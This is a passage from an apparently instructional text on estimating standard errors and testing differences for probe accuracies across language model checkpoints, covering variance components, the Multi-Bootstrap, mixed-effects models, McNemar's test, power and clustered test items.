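Here $\sigma^2_{\text{item}}$ is the variance of a single item's score, $p(1-p)$, so the last term is the square of the test sampling error. More probe runs reduce only the second term. If every checkpoint's probes use the same training sample, $R$ is 1 however many checkpoints there are.

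The formula assumes that the checkpoints, training samples and test items are independent random draws. Training samples from one small pool are not independent, because they overlap and so share some of their error, as repeated splits do. The probe-seed variance should be the variance in true accuracy between seeds, excluding flips of borderline items, because $p(1-p)$ already includes those.

The formula also assumes no interactions. If some training samples suit some checkpoints better than others, and every checkpoint uses every sample, the interaction adds its variance divided by $MR$, which matters when $M$ and $R$ are both small. An interaction between checkpoints and items adds a variance divided by $Mn$, which is tiny for a large test set. Part of $p(1-p)$ comes from this second interaction, since the probe gets some items right on one checkpoint and wrong on another. Averaging over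 checkpoints shrinks that part, so the formula's last term is slightly too large when $M$ is large.

### An invented example

Take standard deviations of 1.0 point for the pretraining seed, 0.5 for the probe seed and 0.8 for the training sample, all invented for illustration. The accuracy is 0.90 on 2,000 items, so a single item's score has a standard deviation of 30 points. With one checkpoint, one training sample and ten probe runs, the variance in squared points is

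$$\frac{1.0^2}{1} + \frac{0.5^2}{10} + \frac{0.8^2}{1} + \frac{30^2}{2000} = 1.000 + 0.025 + 0.640 + 0.450 = 2.115$$

The standard error is the square root of this variance, 1.45 points. The usual error bar over the ten reruns would be $0.5/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.16 points, about a ninth of that. An interaction between checkpoint and training sample with a standard deviation of 0.4 points would raise the standard error only to 1.51 points.

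For a claim about this checkpoint alone, the first term drops out and the standard error is 1.06 points. The choice of training sample is then the largest source of variation.

### Where extra compute helps

The table applies the formula to other designs with the same invented components.

| Change to the design | $M$ | $K$ | $R$ | $n$ | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10 | 1 | 2,000 | 1.45 |
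| 100 times as many probe runs | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 1.45 |
| Ten times as many test items | 1 | 10 | 1 | 20,000 | 1.31 |
| A new training sample for each run | 1 | 10 | 10 | 2,000 | 1.24 |
| Five checkpoints | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2,000 | 1.15 |
| Five checkpoints, a new training sample for each run | 5 | 2 | 10 | 2,000 | 0.86 |
| The same, with 8,000 test items | 5 | 2 | 10 | 8,000 | 0.63 |

Every row except the second uses ten probe runs. Spreading those ten runs over five checkpoints and ten training samples cuts the standard error from 1.45 to 0.86 points, but it requires more labelled examples and access to the other checkpoints.

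The number of probe runs per checkpoint should depend on cost. If each checkpoint costs $c_{\text{ckpt}}$ and each probe run costs $c_{\text{probe}}$, the variance for a fixed budget is smallest at

$$K = \frac{\sigma_{\text{probe}}}{\sigma_{\text{pretrain}}}\sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{ckpt}}}{c_{\text{probe}}}}$$

If it takes 20 minutes to compute the activations of a downloaded checkpoint and one minute to train a probe, $K$ is about 2. If the researcher has to pretrain each checkpoint for four and a half days, $K$ rises to about 40.

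In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) used a similar formula, with an interaction term, to plan experiments on agents that learn to find a ball on small grid maps. He trained two types of agent from 30 seeds each, tested them on 64 maps and replayed each test three times. The seeds correspond to pretraining seeds and the maps to test items. For the simpler agent, the variance component for maps was 0.091, so the choice of maps alone gives a standard error of √(0.091/64), or 3.8 points. With 64 maps, therefore, no number of seeds could narrow a 95% interval for new maps to ±5 points.

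The best use of compute also depended on the measure. Reveron-Fonseca calculated how many seeds were needed to get a ±5-point interval for the difference between the two agents on the fixed set of maps. Playing each test three times instead of once lowered the number from 21 to 18 for the final success rate, and from 181 to 90 for a yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent had learned the task. The second drop was larger because replaying the same agent often changed the verdict.

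### Varying several sources at once

Bouthillier and colleagues tested the advice to spread runs over many sources of variation. Their most thorough procedure repeated everything in each of 100 runs, including the hyperparameter search, and took 1,070 hours. The faster procedures ran the search once, then kept those hyperparameters and varied some of the other sources over 100 runs. This took 21 hours, or 51 times less.

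Varying only the initial weights, the usual practice at the time, gave an estimate at best as precise as two runs of the thorough procedure. Varying only the data split was as precise as 2 to 10 thorough runs, depending on the task. Varying everything except the hyperparameters was as precise as 2 to 100 thorough runs, and took no more compute than the other low-compute procedures.

Varying another source of randomness across runs makes their average more precise because it lowers the correlation between them. Runs with a source in common, such as repeated splits of one dataset, are correlated, and averaging can't remove the error they share. In the invented example, a single probe run has a variance of 2.34, and averaging unlimited reruns on the same checkpoint and training sample reduces the variance only to 2.09. That average is as precise as one from 1.12 fully independent repetitions.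 Bouthillier and colleagues started every BERT run from the same pretrained checkpoint, so their figures for BERT don't include variation from the pretraining seed.

Some probing studies vary two sources together. *From Seeds to Semantics* (2026) probed diffusion models, a type of image generator. It ran each probe three times, changing the training subset and probe seed each time but keeping the same test set. Across 735 conditions in a dataset of faces, the median standard deviation was 0.78 points and the largest was 3.51. These were calculated by dividing the sum of squared deviations by 3. Dividing by 2, the usual correction for a small sample, raises the median to 0.96. The invented values of 0.5 and 0.8 points combine to 0.94, which is close to that median, so they are realistic for at least one set of probes.

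The three-seed replication in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* also changes the split and the probe's initial weights together, on the grounds that its conclusions depend on the total variation. Changing both at once is enough for an error bar, but not for deciding where to use extra compute, because it doesn't separate their effects.

### The Multi-Bootstrap

With probes from several checkpoints, a researcher can estimate the standard error without knowing the variance components. Sellam and colleagues proposed the Multi-Bootstrap for this when they released their 25 BERT checkpoints.

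1. Make a table with a row for each test item and a column for each checkpoint, and enter 1 where the probe was right and 0 where it was wrong. If a checkpoint has several probe runs, enter the share of runs that were right.
2. Draw $n$ rows at random with replacement and, separately, $M$ columns in the same way.
3. Average the scores where the drawn rows and columns meet.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The standard deviation of the resulting averages estimates the standard error, and their middle 95% gives a confidence interval.

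If item $i$ comes up $A_i$ times in a draw and checkpoint $j$ comes up $B_j$ times, the average in step 3 is

$$\hat\theta^* = \frac{1}{nM}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{M}A_iB_j\,y_{ij}$$

For a measure such as AUC, the researcher computes it for each drawn column on the drawn rows and then averages over the columns.

Drawing whole rows and columns preserves the dependence between scores that share an item or a checkpoint. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (Owen, 2007) analysed the same resampling scheme for data such as film ratings, where each rating belongs to both a customer and a film. An ordinary bootstrap would draw single scores as if they were independent. In a full table of 2,000 items and 25 checkpoints, that would understate the variance due to checkpoints by a factor of about 2,000.

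The method can also compare two treatments, and the sampling depends on whether their checkpoints are paired. In a paired design, each checkpoint has a version with the treatment and one without. The researcher uses the same drawn rows and columns for both versions and records the difference, so error common to both cancels. In an unpaired design, the treatments have separate checkpoints, so the researcher draws columns separately for each but uses the same rows for both. When the baseline is a single checkpoint with a fixed score, the researcher resamples only the other treatment's results.

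Sellam and colleagues test whether a treatment improves a score by using the share of draws with a negative difference as the p-value. A p-value is meant to be the probability of a result at least as strong as the observed one if the treatment has no benefit. The draws centre on the observed difference instead of zero, so the share below zero approximates that probability only if the distribution is roughly symmetric.

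### Two treatments for gender bias

Sellam and colleagues applied the method to the measure of gender bias described earlier, the correlation between a classifier's bias for 60 occupations and real employment statistics. They trained each of the 25 BERT checkpoints for another 50,000 steps on text with randomly swapped gendered pronouns. This lowered the average correlation from 0.423 to 0.261, with a p-value of 0.001 in a paired comparison.

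They then pretrained 25 new checkpoints to test whether using the swapped text from the start would help more. This comparison was unpaired. The average correlation was 0.192 for the new checkpoints and 0.256 for those with the added steps. The table gives the result for three ways of resampling. The last column is the standard error that each p-value implies if the draws are roughly normal.

| What the bootstrap resamples | Difference in correlation | p-value | Implied standard error |
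|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints and occupations | −0.064 | 0.132 | 0.057 |
| Checkpoints only | −0.070 | 0.005 | 0.027 |
| Occupations only | −0.067 | 0.053 | 0.041 |

The estimated difference hardly changes between rows, but the standard error does. Each source adds to the variance, so leaving one out shrinks the standard error and makes the same difference look more certain. The two smaller standard errors combine to $\sqrt{0.027^2+0.041^2}$, or about 0.05, which is close to the value from resampling both.

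The smaller p-values support narrower claims. The p-value of 0.005 is evidence that pretraining on swapped text gives a lower correlation on these 60 occupations. The p-value of 0.053 is about whether these checkpoints would differ on other occupations. A test of the general claim that one treatment reduces gender bias more than the other has to account for both sources of variation, and the evidence for that claim is weak.

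Because each p-value comes from only 1,000 draws, the p-value of 0.053 has a standard error of about 0.007, and a new set of 1,000 draws could easily give a value below 0.05. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (Hesterberg, 2014) recommends at least 10,000 draws for routine use, which usually takes little time on saved predictions.

### What the theorem assumes and the method leaves out

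Sellam and colleagues prove that the spread of $\hat\theta^*$ around the observed average approaches the spread of the observed average around the true value. The theorem assumes that the checkpoints are independent draws from the training procedure, that the test items are independent draws from their population, and that the scores have finite variance, as scores of zero or one always do. The proof covers only measures that are averages over items, which excludes AUC, but Sellam and colleagues expect the result to hold for AUC too.

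The theorem also requires the numbers of checkpoints and items to grow together without limit. It gives no rate of convergence, so it guarantees nothing about an experiment with three or five checkpoints.

Resampling a probe's predictions can't show how they would change if the probe were trained on a different sample. Suppose a researcher trains one probe on each of 25 checkpoints, all with the same training sample. With the invented components, the true standard error is 1.07 points, but the Multi-Bootstrap would give about 0.71, because all 25 probes share the same deviation due to the training sample. The p-value of 0.132 for the two bias treatments has the same limitation, since all the classifiers were trained on the same dataset.

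A simple remedy is to give each checkpoint its own training sample. The differences between columns then include the effect of the training sample, and the true standard error falls to 0.73 points. In a paired design, both versions of a checkpoint should use the same sample. If the samples for different checkpoints overlap heavily, some of the shared error remains, and the bootstrap still does not account for it.

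Another option is to train a probe for every combination of checkpoint and training sample, and to resample the training samples as a third dimension. This makes the bootstrap more conservative. Owen showed that a bootstrap over two dimensions counts the variance from interactions and leftover noise about three times. A third dimension raises this to about seven times in the extreme case where all the variance comes from these sources, according to *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011). The bootstrap overestimates the variance only slightly when items and checkpoints each have large effects of their own.

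### Intervals from a few seeds

A bootstrap draws from the observed checkpoints, whose scores vary less around their own average than around the true mean. According to Hesterberg, this makes the bootstrap standard error for an average of $M$ values too small by a factor of $\sqrt{(M-1)/M}$, which is 0.82 for three checkpoints.

With so few values, the interval also needs a multiplier larger than 1.96, taken from the t-distribution. The table shows how often an interval of ±1.96 bootstrap standard errors would contain the true mean if scores were normally distributed and the checkpoints were the only source of error.

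| Checkpoints | Bootstrap standard error relative to the usual one | Multiplier for a 95% t-interval | Actual coverage of the ±1.96 bootstrap interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.82 | 4.30 | 75% |
| 5 | 0.89 | 2.78 | 85% |
| 10 | 0.95 | 2.26 | 90% |
| 20 | 0.97 | 2.09 | 93% |

The shortfall is usually smaller in a real Multi-Bootstrap, because test sampling error makes up part of the total variance and overcounted interactions widen the interval a little. For example, with three checkpoints, a pretraining standard deviation of 1.0 point, 2,000 items, and a third of the item variance coming from interactions with the checkpoint, the true standard error is 0.83 points and the bootstrap gives about 0.80. The interval is still too narrow, because the multiplier is not adjusted for how poorly three values determine a standard deviation.

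P-values can also be misleadingly small when there are few seeds. Sellam and colleagues compared BERT after one and two million training steps, using five pairs of checkpoints, and reported a p-value below 0.001 for an improvement of 0.7 points on one task. Even if all five pairs favoured longer training, that would happen by chance one time in 32 if training length made no difference, so five pairs can't give a p-value below about 0.03 without assumptions about how the scores are distributed.

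*GlucoPRISM* (2026), a study of a model of blood glucose readings, shows that results from three seeds can be misleading. The study held the probe and data folds fixed, changed only the pretraining seed and averaged the scores over 14 combinations of task and patient group. With three seeds, the average was 68.01 and the standard deviation was 0.15. Adding three more seeds raised the average to 68.44 and the standard deviation to 0.53. More draws from the same distribution don't systematically increase a standard deviation, although *GlucoPRISM* describes the wider spread as expected from the extra draws. The scores from the first three seeds were probably close together by luck. If the true standard deviation is 0.53, three seeds give 0.15 or less about 8% of the time.

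The results for individual combinations suggest the same conclusion. Their typical standard deviation over seeds was 1.56, so the average of 14 combinations would have a standard deviation of about 0.42 if their errors were independent. For the first three seeds, the interval of ±1.96 standard errors is 67.84 to 68.18. The t-interval, 67.64 to 68.38, is more than twice as wide but still excludes the six-seed average.

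A t-interval over checkpoints doesn't include error that all of them share, such as the choice of test items, but a researcher can add it. Suppose someone probes five checkpoints once each, with a new training sample every time, and the five accuracies have a standard deviation $s$ of 1.37 points, as the invented components imply. The combined standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s^2}{M} + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{1.37^2}{5} + \frac{30^2}{2000}} \approx 0.91 \text{ points}$$

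The multiplier should lie between 2.78, for five values, and 1.96, because only the first term depends on a poorly estimated standard deviation. Satterthwaite's approximation turns the mixture into an equivalent number of degrees of freedom:

$$\nu = \frac{\mathrm{SE}^4}{(s^2/M)^2/(M-1)} \approx 19$$

The multiplier for 19 degrees of freedom is 2.09, which gives an interval of ±1.9 points. A t-interval over the five checkpoints alone would be ±1.7 points. This calculation requires no special software, and with fewer than about ten checkpoints it is safer than the bootstrap.

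### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model estimates the variance components and the standard error together. The researcher fits it to the individual scores, each labelled by checkpoint, training sample and item. The model treats the deviation of each checkpoint, sample and item as a random draw, called a random effect, and fitting it gives the variances that best fit the scores. Quantities of direct interest, such as the difference between two treatments, are fixed effects.

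*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) gives R code for such a model, with random effects for each session with a language model and each test item. For probes, checkpoints take the place of sessions. The code uses Satterthwaite's approximation, so its tests account for a small number of sessions. The paper also warns that if a treatment's effect varies between sessions or items, the model may need random effects for that variation.

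Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023), in *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, use these models to compare two systems over several training runs. They fit one model in which both systems have the same average and another in which the averages can differ. The ratio of the first model's likelihood to the second's shows how much worse the first fits the data, and a ratio near zero is evidence of a real difference between the systems. The same framework can test whether the difference depends on a property of the items, such as sentence length or word rarity.

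Their basic model has a random effect for each sentence but none for each training run. Differences between runs therefore go into the residual variance, which is divided by the total number of scores instead of the number of runs when computing the standard error. To support a general claim about a training procedure, the model needs a random effect for each run, which for probes means each checkpoint.

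Hagmann and colleagues also compute a reliability coefficient, the share of the total variance that comes from the objects under study rather than noise. The 96% share for pretraining seeds in the gender-bias experiment is a coefficient of this kind, with checkpoints as the objects. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports a related calculation for sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into simpler features. The calculation used four variants, each trained from three seeds, with nine snapshots of every run. On two of the benchmark scores, differences between variants accounted for 9% and 10% of the variance. Pure noise would also give a share above zero, because averages of noisy scores differ by chance.

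Compared with the Multi-Bootstrap, a mixed-effects model can include the training sample directly and can handle missing combinations. But it assumes normally distributed effects, which suits average accuracy better than individual predictions scored 0 or 1. For those, a logistic version is often more appropriate. With few checkpoints, the model can also estimate the pretraining variance as zero when it isn't. In the three-checkpoint example above, this would happen about one time in eight, and the standard error would then leave out variation from the pretraining seed.

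### When there is only one checkpoint

With a single checkpoint, the researcher has to estimate the pretraining variance from other models, such as the smaller PolyPythias models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) did this for differences between separately trained models, some of which had only one seed. It pooled the seed variance from the models with several seeds and added it to a bootstrap over test items. This assumes that the single-seed models would vary as much across seeds as the others.

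A researcher who is unsure of the pretraining standard deviation can report the interval for several values. In the example with one checkpoint and ten probe runs, the standard error is 1.17 points if the pretraining standard deviation is 0.5 points, 1.45 if it is 1.0 and 2.26 if it is 2.0. If the conclusion holds even at 2.0 points, the exact value doesn't matter. If it fails at 0.5, the researcher should limit the claim to that checkpoint.

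## Testing whether two probe accuracies differ

Many claims about probes are comparisons, for example that layer 8 encodes tense better than layer 7 or that a probe with a hidden layer is more accurate than a linear one. Testing such a claim requires a standard error for the difference between two accuracies. When both probes classify the same test items, that standard error is usually much smaller than one calculated by treating the two accuracies as independent.

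### Why comparing separate intervals fails

Suppose the tense probes at layers 7 and 8 score 89% and 90% on the same 1,000 sentences. If we count only the error from sampling test sentences, the 95% intervals are 87.1% to 90.9% for layer 7 and 88.1% to 91.9% for layer 8. These intervals overlap, but overlap alone doesn't mean there is no evidence of a difference.

Checking whether two 95% confidence intervals overlap is too strict a test, even when each probe has its own test set. The standard error of a difference between independent accuracies is $\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2+\mathrm{SE}_B^2}$, or about 1.4 times either standard error if the two are similar. In that case, the intervals separate only when the accuracies differ by more than 3.92 times either standard error. Equally accurate probes would differ by that much about 0.6% of the time, not the intended 5%.

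Shared test items make the overlap rule even less suitable. An unlucky draw of hard sentences lowers both accuracies, so much of the sampling error cancels in the difference. Miller gives the standard error for this case:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2+\mathrm{SE}_B^2-2\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B\,\mathrm{corr}(A,B)}$$

Here $\mathrm{corr}(A,B)$ is the correlation between the two probes' scores on individual items. If only the layer-8 probe is right on 30 sentences and only the layer-7 probe on 20, the correlation is 0.74. The standard error of the difference is then 0.71 points, compared with 1.37 for independent test sets. If the counts are 17 and 7, the standard error falls to 0.49 points. Both cases have the same accuracies, 90% and 89%, so researchers can't calculate the standard error from the accuracies alone and need to save each probe's prediction for every item.

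### McNemar's test

Items that both probes get right, or both get wrong, contribute nothing to the difference in accuracy. McNemar's test therefore uses only the items on which one probe is right and the other wrong. Let $b$ be the number of items that only the first probe gets right, and $c$ the number that only the second gets right. If the probes are equally accurate in the population, each such item is as likely to favour one probe as the other, like a coin toss. The difference $b-c$ then has mean zero and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{b+c}$, which gives the test statistic

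$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}, \qquad \chi^2=z^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

The difference is significant at the 5% level if $z$ is above 1.96 or below −1.96, or equivalently if $\chi^2$ is above 3.84. With counts of 30 and 20, $z$ is 1.41 and the p-value is 0.16. With 17 and 7, $z$ is 2.04 and the p-value is 0.04. A test that treats the two accuracies as independent gives a p-value of 0.47 in both cases.

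### The paired bootstrap and the permutation test

A paired bootstrap works like the paired Multi-Bootstrap but resamples only the test sentences, keeping both probes' results for each sentence drawn. With counts of 30 and 20, the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy is about −0.4 to 2.4 points.

The null hypothesis of a permutation test is that the two probes are interchangeable. The researcher swaps the probes' results on each sentence with probability one half, computes the difference over the whole test set, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the difference is at least as large, in either direction, as the one observed. For accuracy, swapping changes the difference only on sentences where one probe is right and the other wrong, so the test is the same as an exact version of McNemar's test.

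| Method | What it treats as random | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| McNemar's test | Which probe is right, on items where only one is | A p-value for accuracy |
| Paired bootstrap | Which items are in the test set | A confidence interval for any measure |
| Permutation test | Which probe produced which of the two results for an item | A p-value for any measure |

The last two methods also work for measures such as AUC and F1, which are not averages over items. When testing a difference in AUC, swapping raw scores can give misleading results if the two probes produce scores on different scales. Converting each probe's scores to ranks before swapping avoids this.

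All three methods hold the two trained probes fixed, so a small p-value does not mean that the gap would remain after retraining. For example, if there are 100,000 test sentences and exactly one probe is right on 5% of them, a gap of 0.2 points is significant ($z=2.8$). But if each probe's true accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.3 points over probe seeds, the gap has a standard deviation of 0.42 points, and retraining with new seeds could easily reverse which probe is ahead.

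To test a claim about the checkpoint, the researcher can train both probes on each of several splits, take the difference in accuracy within each split, and apply Nadeau and Bengio's correction to those differences. A claim about the training procedure requires several checkpoints and can be tested with the paired form of the Multi-Bootstrap.

### How many test items a comparison needs

Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when it exists, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%. For a paired comparison, it depends on the true gap $\Delta$ and on the disagreement rate $q$, the share of items that only one probe gets right. The difference between the probes' scores on one item is 1, −1 or 0. Its mean is $\Delta$ and its mean square is $q$, so its variance is $q-\Delta^2$. Putting this variance into Miller's sample-size formula gives

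$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(q-\Delta^2)}{\Delta^2}$$

The value 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. For a gap of 0.5 points and 5% disagreement, $n$ is about 15,700 items. With independent test sets and accuracies around 0.90, the variance is $2\times0.9\times0.1=0.18$ instead of 0.05, so each probe needs about 56,500 items of its own.

Most probing studies have a fixed test set, so the table gives the smallest accuracy gap, in percentage points, that a test would detect with 80% power.

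| Test items | Paired, 2% disagreement | Paired, 5% | Paired, 10% | Independent test sets, accuracy 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| 4,000 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 16,000 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

With 1,000 sentences and 5% disagreement, a true gap of 1 point between layers 7 and 8 would usually go undetected.

A researcher can estimate power by simulation instead of with a formula, as Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) propose in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*. The researcher chooses an accuracy gap and a disagreement rate, generates thousands of artificial test sets with those properties, and runs McNemar's test on each. The power is the share of test sets that give a significant result in the right direction. In the paper's example, two models disagree on 10% of items and the new one is 2 points more accurate, so only the new model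 is right on 6% of items and only the old model on 4%. The power is about 0.25 with 500 items and nearly 0.80 with 2,000.

Low power also distorts significant results. With 500 items, 10% disagreement and a true gap of 2 points, an observed gap has to reach about 2.8 points to be significant, so every significant result in the right direction overstates the true gap. Card and colleagues estimate the average exaggeration at a factor of 1.9, compared with 1.1 for 2,000 items.

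The disagreement rate must be estimated before the test, and validation data are a good source for it. Card and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between agreement rates on validation data and on test data across 144 systems submitted to a question-answering benchmark. They advise against computing power from the gap observed in the same experiment, because a gap that is overestimated by chance makes the experiment look more powerful than it was.

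For probes that depend on the seed, averaging over seeds can reduce the number of items needed. Miller's formula splits the variance of the difference into a part from the items and a part from repeated runs on the same item, and the second part shrinks as the number of runs grows. Suppose the variance of 0.05 consists of 0.02 from the items and 0.03 from borderline items that flip between probe seeds. With ten seeds per probe, the variance falls to 0.023, and about 7,200 items are enough to detect a gap of 0.5 points. This assumes that flips on different items are independent, as they roughly were in Jordan's image classifiers after full training.

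By default, the Python library *evalci* (2026) uses a formula for two proportions that ignores any pairing between the two sets of results. When both probes are tested on the same items, its simulation mode is the better choice because it lets the user set the share of items on which the probes' results are linked.

### Power in real probing experiments

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) applied the simulation method to probes in *On the data requirements of probing*. They trained probes on tasks such as predicting tense and detecting swapped words. They used 256 to 65,536 sentences for training and a quarter as many for testing, and repeated each experiment with five seeds. They then drew samples from the test predictions, ran McNemar's test on each sample, and calculated the share of significant results over all seeds.

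| Comparison | Task | Test items needed for 80% power | Training items recommended by their formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT against BERT after 200 steps of training on scrambled text | Swapped words | 256 | 17,000 to 50,000 |
| GloVe against GloVe with noise of variance 0.1 | Tense | 1,024 | – |
| BERT against GloVe | Tense | 4,096 (1,024 was too few) | 158,000 to 4.6 million |
| GloVe against GloVe with noise of variance 0.03 | Tense | Up to 16,384 | – |
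| Logistic regression against a probe with 20 hidden units, both on BERT | Swapped words | More than 16,384, if any number is enough | 801,000 to 7.8 million |

The result for BERT and GloVe fits the simple formula. In the largest experiment, their accuracies differed by 3.2 points, a gap that would take about 1,500 test items to detect if the probes disagreed on 20% of sentences. But the training sets grew along with the test sets, so some of the gain in power may have come from better-trained probes.

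A shortage of test items explains the last comparison less well. At 16,384 items, the average gap between the two kinds of probe was 1.3 points. A gap of that size in every seed would give more than 80% power unless the probes disagreed on over a third of the sentences. The gap probably varied between seeds, with a few poor runs producing most of the average; Zhu and colleagues mention that some runs ended in poor solutions. Alternatively, each simulation may have used only part of the test set.

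The simulations draw from predictions the probes have already made, which amounts to assuming that the observed gap is the true one. This is close to the practice Card and colleagues advise against. The estimates are more trustworthy for the large gaps than for the small ones.

#### The sample-size formula

Zhu and colleagues also give a formula for choosing the size of the training set from a small pilot study. It uses a bound from learning theory on how far a trained classifier's accuracy can fall below that of the best classifier of the same type. If there are $|\mathcal{F}|$ possible classifiers and $n$ training examples, the shortfall is greater than

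$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability less than $\delta$. Zhu and colleagues set the bound equal to half the gap from the pilot study, on the grounds that two accuracies can't change order if each moves by less than half the gap. They then solve for $n$.

Zhu and colleagues miscount the classifiers. A logistic regression on $D$-dimensional activations has $D+1$ weights. If each weight has 32 bits, it can take $2^{32}$ values. The paper multiplies these two numbers to get $2^{32}\times(D+1)$ classifiers. But each value of one weight can be combined with any value of the others, so there are $(2^{32})^{D+1}$ combinations.

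The bound depends only on the logarithm of this number, but the error in the bound is still large. For 65,536 training examples, $\delta=10^{-8}$ and $D=4{,}096$, their count gives the bound they report, 0.039, while the correct count gives 1.67. Two accuracies can never differ by more than 1, so this bound rules nothing out. For BERT's 768 dimensions, the correct bound is 0.72, which is more than the 0.5 gap between guessing and perfect accuracy on a two-class task. With the correct count, the recommended training set for the 3.2-point gap between BERT and GloVe would grow from about 370,000 sentences to about 130 million.

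With their count, the formula's result also barely depends on the probe's complexity. The probe with 20 hidden units has 20 times as many weights as the logistic regression, but it would need only 6% more data for the same gap. Even as published, the recommendations are unstable because they depend on the square of a noisy pilot gap. For BERT and GloVe, they ranged from 158,000 to 4.6 million sentences.

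None of this affects the simulated power results, which come from McNemar's tests on the probes' predictions and do not use the bound. Separately, the paper wrongly defines the entries in McNemar's statistic as probabilities, when the test needs counts. With proportions, $\chi^2$ is too small by a factor of $n$ and can never exceed 1, so no comparison could reach the significance threshold of 3.84. The simulations produced significant differences, so they presumably used counts. Card and colleagues print the same expression but correctly describe its entries as numbers of items.

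### When test items come in groups

McNemar's test and the ordinary bootstrap and permutation test assume that items are independent. Tokens from the same sentence are not, because a probe that handles a sentence badly may get several tokens in it wrong.

The design effect measures how much this inflates the variance of an average. For groups of $m$ items, it is

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between two items from the same group. In a comparison of two probes, the relevant correlation is between the differences in their scores. Suppose a test set has 20,000 tokens in 1,000 sentences of 20 tokens each, and $\rho$ is 0.1. The design effect is 2.9, so the test set is worth only about 6,900 independent tokens. It seemed large enough to detect a gap of 0.5 points at 5% disagreement, but that would take about 45,500 tokens from 2,300 sentences.

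Miller's standard error for a paired comparison with groups adds up the differences within each group before squaring them:

$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{g}\Big(\sum_{i\in g}(d_i-\bar d)\Big)^2}$$

Here $d_i$ is the difference between the probes' scores on item $i$, $\bar d$ is its average, and $g$ runs over the groups. Resampling by group means drawing whole sentences with replacement and keeping every token in each. A permutation test swaps the two probes' results for a whole sentence at once. If several sentences come from one document, grouping by document is safer.

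McNemar's test also has a version for grouped items. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* uses it to compare patients' answers to several questions with their relatives' answers. If group $k$ has $n_k$ items, of which only the first probe gets $b_k$ right and only the second gets $c_k$ right, the statistic is

$$\chi^2=\frac{\left(\sum_k (b_k-c_k)/n_k\right)^2}{\sum_k\left((b_k-c_k)/n_k\right)^2}$$

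This version weights short and long sentences equally, so it tests the average difference per sentence rather than per token.

Resampling whole groups works poorly when there are few of them. Qiu (2026) tested this in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* with a language model and school mathematics problems, many of which were variants of the same template. Every test had 100 problems, but the number of templates varied between tests.

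| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Coverage of 95% intervals that ignore templates | Coverage when resampling whole templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 | 51% | 85% |

In a similar test on programming tasks, resampling whole code repositories gave 53% coverage with two repositories and 0% with one, since a single group contains no information about how groups differ. Qiu instead estimates $\rho$ from other data and multiplies the ordinary standard error by the square root of the design effect. This raised coverage to between 93% and 98% on the tests with few templates, and to about 95% on the programming tasks. A researcher whose test sentences come from five documents could do the same with an estimate of $\rho$ from a larger collection. But Qiu studied single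 scores, and $\rho$ may be smaller for the difference between two probes, because the difficulty shared within a group affects both probes and partly cancels.

### Very small test sets

The normal approximation behind $z$ is unreliable when the probes disagree on only a few examples, as may happen with a small test set. The exact version of McNemar's test uses coin-toss probabilities instead. If all $k$ disagreements favour the same probe, the two-sided p-value is $2/2^k$, so even a unanimous result needs at least six disagreements to be significant at the 5% level. On 16 test sentences, the size Reblitz-Richardson used for each moral category, a probe with a perfect score would be significantly better than another only if the other got 10 or fewer right.

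The exact test is more conservative than it needs to be. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared several versions of the test by calculating how often each rejects a true null hypothesis in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs.

| Version | Average false-positive rate | Highest false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 4.3% | 5.4% |
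| Exact | 2.0% | 3.7% |
| Mid-p | 3.5% | 5.0% |

The mid-p version subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided p-value. For counts of 17 and 7, the exact p-value is 0.064, the mid-p value is 0.043 and the normal approximation gives 0.041. Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-p version because its false positive rate never exceeded the 5% level in their scenarios and it had almost as much power as the normal approximation.

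Small test sets distort confidence intervals for the difference more than they distort p-values. If two probes make the same predictions on all 20 test items, every bootstrap sample gives a difference of zero, so the interval has zero width. Yet two probes that disagree on 14% of items in the population would still agree on all 20 test items about 5% of the time.

Bowyer and colleagues simulated paired comparisons with 3 to 100 items and found that intervals from the normal approximation and the bootstrap contained the true difference much too rarely on the smaller test sets. They recommend a Bayesian interval, which starts by assuming that all accuracies are equally plausible, models the correlation between the two sets of results, and keeps the differences that fit the data best. Their simulated data came from the same kind of model, which favours this method. When they changed the distribution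 of true accuracies, the Bayesian interval's coverage was still generally no worse than that of the normal approximation.

### A published test across many tasks

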